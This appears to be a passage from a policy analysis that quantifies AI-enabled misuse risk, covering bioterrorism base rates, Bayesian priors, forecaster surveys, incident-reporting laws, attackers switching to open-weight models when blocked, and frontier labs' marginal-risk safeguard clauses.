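Still, the argument is more useful for explaining why a forecast failed than for making one. Phishing appeared to meet all four conditions, yet adoption was low. Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow that adoption might be gradual, in which case the flat figures for 2023 were a bad basis for predicting 2026. If the share of attackers using AI starts at 1% and doubles every three months, it is still only 4% after six months, which is easy to miss in crime statistics, but it reaches 64% after 18 months. Analysts therefore need to track adoption directly,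 for instance by having investigators record whether each attack in a random sample involved AI.

### Four years without an attack

For biological weapons there is no adoption to track. Murray and colleagues call them an exception to the general shortage of data, because the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the rate. The limit is a weak one. If attacks occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is compatible, at 95% confidence, with n quiet years:

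λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

The public has had access to ChatGPT and its successors for about four years. Four years without an attack give an upper limit of 0.75 attacks a year, and at that rate, the chance of at least one attack in a given year would be 53%. Lowering the limit to 1% a year would take 300 years without an attack. By comparison, Peters and Eian had nearly 1,300 cases of a machine appearing in a security incident in twelve weeks of data.

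The 300 years would also have to be alike. Today's models know far more biology than those of 2022, so the early years are weak evidence of the current risk. If only the past year is relevant, the limit is three attacks a year. Waiting for more data won't solve this, because the models will change again well before the record is long enough.

### How the prior decides the answer

Hardly anyone believes that there could be 0.75 such attacks a year, because people have other reasons for thinking them rare. Bayesian statistics allows an analyst to include those reasons as a prior, a probability distribution for the rate before looking at the record. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, which acts like an imaginary earlier record of *a* attacks in *b* years. After n real years with no attacks, the expected rate is

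a / (b + n)

The table applies this to four quiet years, with different priors:

| Prior | Expected attacks a year | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Like one attack in 10 years | 0.071 | 0.21 |
| Like one attack in 100 years | 0.0096 | 0.029 |
| Like one attack in 333 years | 0.0030 | 0.0089 |

The highest estimate is more than 80 times the lowest, although all four use the same data. In the bottom row, the four quiet years lowered the estimate by only about 1%, so an analyst who reports 0.3% a year "based on the record" is using a number that comes almost entirely from the prior.

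Two analysts who start with the same average can also revise their estimates very differently after a first attack. Suppose both expect 0.01 attacks a year, but one is fairly sure of it (a prior equivalent to seeing one attack in 100 years) and the other isn't (a prior equivalent to a tenth of an attack in ten years). After four years without an attack, their estimates are still close, at 0.96% and 0.71%. If an attack happens in the fifth year, the first analyst's estimate rises to 1.9% and the second's to 7.3%, so analysts should publish the whole prior, not only its average. Both would probably also need a new model after an attack because, as critics of the US bioterrorism assessment pointed out, attackers and defenders would change their behaviour.

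### Banned accounts and blocked requests

A lab with no attacks on record will still have seen people ask for help with one. IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about an alleged mass-shooting threat in a user's conversation with Claude. Labs also ban accounts and block requests. These precursors are far more common than attacks, but they may not be a reliable substitute for the missing attack data.

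Counts of banned accounts alone add nothing to the estimate of how often attacks happen. Suppose a lab bans 1,000 accounts a year for seeking help with biological weapons, and in four years none of the 4,000 users has carried out an attack. By the same rule as before, at most 3/4,000 of such users, or 0.075%, go on to attack. Multiplying this by 1,000 users a year gives a limit of 0.75 attacks a year, the same as from the four quiet years alone. With 10,000 bans a year, the limit would still be 0.75, because the number of bans cancels out.

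To learn more, somebody has to find out what the banned users were doing. If the police investigated a random sample of 300 and found that three had started gathering materials, the lab could estimate that 1% of bans involve a serious attempt, or ten a year. The 95% confidence interval would run from about two a year to 29. That is a wide range, but it would be an actual measurement of threat event frequency, at least for users the lab had caught. (The bans may have stopped some users before they got that far, in which case the estimate would be too low.)

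The trend in bans is easier to use than the total, provided the lab's detection methods stay the same, which they rarely do. If bans double from 1,000 to 2,000 because a new classifier catches half of all offenders instead of a quarter, there were 4,000 offenders in both years. Blocked requests are a worse measure than bans, because one persistent user can generate hundreds and some labs block many harmless requests as a safety margin.

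### Building a rate from the number of people who could try

For ransomware, the many past attacks that didn't involve AI are a good starting point. Nobody is known to have caused an epidemic with an engineered virus, so for that scenario the analyst would have to widen the category. It could then include the anthrax letters of 2001 and the ricin case in Ohio, but neither anthrax nor ricin spreads from person to person. The estimate would also still be imprecise with so few events. One event in 30 years, for example, gives an estimate of 3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 19%.

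Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks the scenario down instead. Righetti works at GovAI, a research organisation, and wanted to convert the results of tests on AI models into a level of risk. His scenario is an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, caused by one person or a group of up to five acting without a larger organisation. He multiplies six factors:

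expected deaths a year = people with the means × share who could make a virus × share who would not be stopped × share who would try that year × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

He then asks what would change if an AI system passed two tests. It would have to raise the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory by ten percentage points, and also help people produce attack plans that a panel of experts judged satisfactory. The table shows his central estimates, with an arrow where AI changes them:

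| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would not be stopped | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of an epidemic after a release | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Product: epidemics a year | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.04% → 0.87% | 0.01% → 0.26% |

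(Righetti's summary table labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his text defines the factor as a success rate, and his results fit that reading better.)

The products add up to 0.17% a year without AI and 1.4% with it. Righetti's own figures, from a Monte Carlo simulation, are 0.15% and 1.0%. Biology PhDs account for most of the risk without AI, but graduates in other subjects account for most of it with AI because they are far more numerous. He estimates that AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion.

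The share of people who would try is the factor closest to threat event frequency. Righetti rates the evidence for it as low, since experts disagree and security agencies may hold any good data. Risk is proportional to this share, so an estimate that is ten times too high makes the forecast ten times too high. To estimate the effect of AI, Righetti doubles the share for the two less specialised groups. Without that doubling, the total in the table would rise to only 0.8%, so the extra attempts account for nearly half of the increase. A laboratory trial could test whether AI helps people make a virus, but not whether it makes more people want to make one.

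If people who would fail are as likely to try as people who would succeed, Righetti's figures imply 2.6 attempts a year worldwide without AI, or about 50 in 20 years, where an attempt means at least a month of work. Intelligence agencies could in principle check that number against their files, but they would have to use the same definition of an attempt. Righetti estimates that only 16% of people who put in a month would continue for six, so requiring six months of work would reduce the estimate to 0.4 attempts a year.

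His ranges are wide because so little is known. The 90% range for the annual chance of an epidemic runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it.

### What the forecasters said

Righetti drew on a larger survey that he had helped to run for the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting. For that survey, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI reached various levels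 of capability or if governments and companies took certain precautions. The median expert's answers were:

| Scenario | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with precautions by AI companies and DNA suppliers | 0.4% |

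The precautions were for AI companies to keep frontier models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, and for suppliers of synthetic DNA to be required to screen their customers and orders. Together they remove about nine tenths of the added risk. A lab can't use that figure as the effect of its own safeguards, because an unknown part of the reduction comes from the DNA suppliers' screening.

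The virology condition was met almost at once. Most participants had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. If we take the median expert's conditional forecast literally, the estimate should then have risen from 0.3% to 1.5%. The mistake about timing also suggests that the experts judged the pace of AI progress poorly, though it doesn't show that their estimates of the risk at a given level of capability were wrong.

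By contrast, the results of a later laboratory trial led most forecasters to slightly lower their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they first predicted the results of this randomised trial, which tested whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. The superforecasters' predictions were more accurate than those of the biosecurity and virology experts. The forecasters also thought that if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful, the risk of an outbreak would only double. This seems reasonable, since laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs.

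The forecasts became more similar once the participants had seen the trial's results and one another's answers, but that doesn't mean they are accurate. Righetti's model doesn't independently support the survey, because he used the survey to estimate some of his inputs. The two also measure different things, since the survey covers any epidemic that people cause, with at least ten times as many deaths as in the model.

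Waiting to see what happens is unlikely to show which forecast is right. Someone who gives even odds to true rates of 0.3% and 1.5% a year would, after four years without an event, raise their confidence in the lower rate only from 50% to 51%. Reaching 95% would take about 245 years without an event. Forecasters can build a record on questions that resolve sooner, such as the results of laboratory trials, but skill at those may not carry over to predicting what terrorists will attempt.

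A forecast this uncertain can still be good enough for some decisions. In the earlier break-even example, safeguards cost $20 million a year and prevented 80% of attacks. If Righetti's $100 billion forecast were 1,000 times too high, the added harm would still be $100 million a year, and preventing 80% of it would be worth four times the cost. This assumes that blocked attackers can't switch to another model.

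### What new reporting laws will add

California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

California's law covers misuse mainly when it has caused a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also covers some smaller harms, such as an injury that results from the theft of a model's weights. Ransomware attacks like those in SaferAI's example, which cost the victim about $0.8 million per attack, fall far below the threshold. Banned accounts, blocked requests and plots that the police stop don't count either, since nobody has been harmed.

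The law will therefore produce little data on attempts. The public would hear about a biological attack that killed more than 50 people even without the law, so for biological weapons its main benefit may be establishing whether AI played a part. Even that depends on the developer knowing that its model was used, and it might not know if the attacker had downloaded the model.

It would be more useful to an analyst if each lab reported a yearly count of serious attempts and an estimate of the share it detects. Labs would first have to agree on what to count. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their models.

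## Whether blocked attackers go elsewhere

Even if a lab counted every attempt to misuse its model and every attempt it stopped, it would not know how much harm it had prevented, because some of the people it stopped will have used another model. "The likelihood of misuse" can mean the number of loss events a year that involve one lab's model, or the number worldwide. Better safeguards should reduce the lab's number, but their effect on the worldwide number depends on where blocked attackers go.

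### One safeguard, two forecasts

Suppose 100 people a year want to carry out some attack, and all of them start with the same lab's model. Those who get its full help succeed 4% of the time, and those who use an open-weight model without safeguards succeed 2% of the time. Nobody succeeds without AI. When the lab blocks people, 80% of them move to the open-weight model and the rest give up. The lab then improves its safeguards, and the share of attackers who get past them falls from 50% to 2%.

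| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who get past the lab's safeguards | 50 | 2 |
| Attackers who switch to the open-weight model | 40 | 78.4 |
| Attackers who give up | 10 | 19.6 |
| Successes a year through the lab's model | 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Successes a year through the open-weight model | 0.8 | 1.57 |
| All successes a year | 2.8 | 1.65 |

Successes through the lab's model fall by 96%, but total successes fall by only 41%. In the two-stage formula, the difference comes from p₀, the chance of success without this lab's model. A blocked attacker's average chance of success is 80% × 2% = 1.6%, so p₀ is above zero even though nobody can manage the attack without AI.

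With the lab's help, the same attacker would have had a 4% chance. So 40% of the successes still happen when the safeguards seem to have prevented them. Perfect safeguards would still leave 1.6 successes a year, and stopping the last two attackers would prevent only another 0.05.

The 40% is the share of blocked attackers who switch (80%) multiplied by the other model's relative success rate (one half). Other assumptions about those two numbers give very different results:

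| Blocked attackers who switch | Success rate with the other model | Total before | Total after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Irrelevant | 2.0 | 0.08 | 96% |
| 40% | 2% | 2.4 | 0.86 | 64% |
| 80% | 2% | 2.8 | 1.65 | 41% |
| 80% | 4% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 11% |
| All | 4% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0% |

### What attackers are known to use

Attackers have alternatives. Those the NCSC described in November used both cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to Martin, Artex was the hacking framework attracting the most attention, and the FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. If the same frameworks work with either source of AI, an attacker who loses one source can presumably switch to the other without learning a new tool.

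However, the use of open models isn't evidence of switching. An attacker may have chosen an open model because it was cheap, without ever trying a protected one. Martin's report gives no figure for how many of the attackers had been refused or banned elsewhere. A lab can't get this figure from its own records either, because they stop when it closes the account.

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) offer judgements about switching models but no data on what banned users do next. They think switching is probably easy in most cases. Moving from a closed model to an open one may be harder, because the user may need more computing power and has to get the model working with other software. They also doubt that attackers always know which model would help them most. Some may stay with a famous model when a more obscure one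 would be more dangerous.

Labs could estimate the minimum share of blocked attackers who go elsewhere by sharing details of banned accounts and checking how many of the same people appear at another lab within a month. If 200 out of 1,000 did, at least 20% had switched. The true share could be higher, because some of the others might be running open models on their own computers.

Resold access complicates the count because the reseller may be selling the same lab's model. A buyer avoids the identity checks and perhaps the ban, though the model's refusals and classifiers should still apply. Suppose that ten of the 98 people blocked in the example bought resold access and got full help. Successes through the lab's model would be 0.48 a year instead of 0.08, and the total would be 1.89 instead of 1.65, but the lab would have recorded all ten buyers as blocked.

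### How much worse the alternative is

How open models compare with closed ones depends on the attack. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. But the attackers the NCSC described in November were exploiting familiar weaknesses, which suggests that open models had not yet given ordinary criminals abilities like Astra's. Comparing a lab's tests with what criminals happened to do can't show how large the gap is.

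A model a year behind the frontier may be just as good at exploiting a well-known flaw, so knowing how many months an open model lags isn't enough to tell whether blocked attackers could succeed with it. In the dispute that led to the Fable 5 suspension, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. To estimate the open model's success rate for the table above, testers would have to run it and the protected model on the same attack, with safeguards disabled on both.

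A small difference in the chance of success at each step compounds over a long attack. The ransomware scenario has nine steps. If attackers using the open model were 90% as likely to succeed at each step as they would be with the protected model, they would be only 39% (0.9⁹) as likely to complete all nine.

Williams and colleagues point out that the two models may also be more useful together than separately. An attacker might take the harmless-looking parts of a project to the lab's protected model and the rest to the open one. If this raised switchers' success rate from 2% to 3%, the better safeguards in the example would cut total successes by 24% instead of 41%. The lab's model would also have contributed to the switchers' successes, even though it refused every openly harmful request.

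### What the labs' policies allow

The labs' position is based on *marginal risk*, the difference that one model makes to the total risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) recommends safety frameworks especially for severe risks where a new model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". On this view, a lab has little reason to turn away legitimate users to block an attack that will happen anyway.

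The most explicit clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first "rigorously confirm" the facts and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, share information to support its claim, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but two weeks later it was still using the existing framework to classify Astra.

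Google DeepMind is less direct in its September 2025 framework. It says the social value of certain safeguards is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied", and that they would protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". The company may also relax the security of a model's weights if public models with weaker security are about as capable. In an earlier version, it said its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but Williams and colleagues note that it removed that line.

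Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans "regardless of what any other company does". These include maintaining or improving its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the more ambitious recommendations "unilaterally", but it promises to aim for them where it can "be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same".

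This is a change from Anthropic's May 2025 policy, under which it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic's reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic now describes its previous policy as a commitment to keep risk acceptable whatever others did, which is hard to reconcile with that clause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, gives a better description. It says the policy had always included a warning that key commitments might change if other developers didn't make similar ones.

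### How two labs can both be right and make things worse

Critics accept that a lab should care about the total, but they worry about what happens when every lab measures itself against the others. Suppose two labs have equally capable models, and 50 of the 100 attackers start with each. Strict safeguards block every attacker, while a model without safeguards helps everyone who tries it. As before, 80% of blocked attackers switch to the most helpful unprotected model available.

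| Labs with strict safeguards | Successes a year |
|---|---|
| Both | 1.6 |
| One | 3.6 |
| Neither | 4.0 |

When one lab drops its safeguards, total successes rise by 2.0 a year, from 1.6 to 3.6. If the other lab then dropped its own, it would add only another 0.4, or 11%, and it may decide that this isn't a meaningful increase. Once both have dropped their safeguards, successes reach 4.0 a year, two and a half times their original level. This is difficult to reverse, because whichever lab restores its safeguards first will prevent only 0.4 successes a year and lose customers to the other. Anthropic calls this a "collective action problem", and the conditional promise in its current policy is a sensible response to it. If two labs each promise to match the other, they are choosing between 4.0 successes a year without safeguards and 1.6 with safeguards at both labs.

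OpenAI's clause also gives some protection against a spiral in which labs keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other. If two labs both had to stay stricter than any competitor they were responding to, the less strict lab could never cite the other to justify loosening its safeguards. A third developer with no such rule could still lead both labs to loosen theirs. Poor measurement could also do this. Williams and colleagues expect labs to overestimate their own safeguards and underestimate their competitors', so two labs could each believe they were the stricter one.

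The measurements are difficult because a lab has to establish what a competitor's model can do, how good its safeguards are, and how attackers would respond to a change. Anthropic had not determined whether even its own Claude Opus 4 had definitely crossed a danger threshold when it released the model with extra protections.

Standards can also slip without anybody dropping their safeguards. *Marginal risk is BS*, a blog post arguing against these clauses, gives the example of ten companies that each increase risk by 1% in a month. Together they increase it by 10%, and if they did this every month, risk would more than triple within a year. Comparing each new model with a fixed point in the past avoids this problem. Anthropic does this in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where its example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

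The post also argues that, with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's share of an unacceptable risk is probably still unacceptable. This is persuasive for a risk such as human extinction, where even a tenth of the total would be far too much. But dividing the total by the number of developers leaves out the attackers who switch developers when blocked. In the two-lab example, each lab starts with half the attackers, but if neither has safeguards, one lab adding them alone can prevent only a tenth of the successful attacks.

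European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues mention it as an example of marginal risk in another industry. It is a much safer comparison than the one in the labs' clauses because it holds newcomers to the best existing standard rather than letting them fall towards the worst. Anterola and colleagues propose something similar for AI, a common minimum threshold that auditors could check and any lab could exceed.

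The strictest labs don't seem to have followed the weakest so far, judging by the wide gap between companies in FAR.AI's tests. Anthropic wrote in its July policy that the situation it fears, in which others press ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. A few months of restraint is weak evidence about what labs will do when a competitor is taking their customers, but it counts against the idea that these clauses lead straight to a collapse.

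### When blocking still helps

Safeguards reduce total harm most when the protected model is well ahead of the alternatives. That lead may not last, so much of the benefit comes early. Suppose the open-weight model in the original example gives half as much help as the lab's model for six months and then catches up. Over the year, the lab's better safeguards prevent about 0.77 successes, three quarters of them in the first six months. Defenders can also use that time to repair their systems, which would make later attacks less likely to succeed whichever model the attackers use. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window" and recommends that governments and labs give defenders advanced AI before attackers can easily get the same capabilities.

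Switching can also delay attackers. If setting up the open model takes 30 days, and attackers give up after an average of 60 days, only 61% of those who start to switch will finish. The better safeguards then cut total successes by 59%, compared with 41% when switching is instant. If attackers give up after an average of a year, the reduction is 44%. Such a delay would do little against the groups the NCSC described, who already have their tools running.

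Finally, a lab's monitoring can expose an attacker who then goes elsewhere. If the police caught a quarter of those who switched in time to prevent their attacks, the better safeguards would reduce successes by 52%, from 2.6 to 1.26 a year. This requires the lab to identify the person behind the account and report them, and the police to act before the attack. Careful attackers might respond by going straight to the open model, where no lab can watch them. If all 100 did so, there would be 2.0 successes a year, more than 1.26 but still fewer than the 2.6 under the weaker safeguards.
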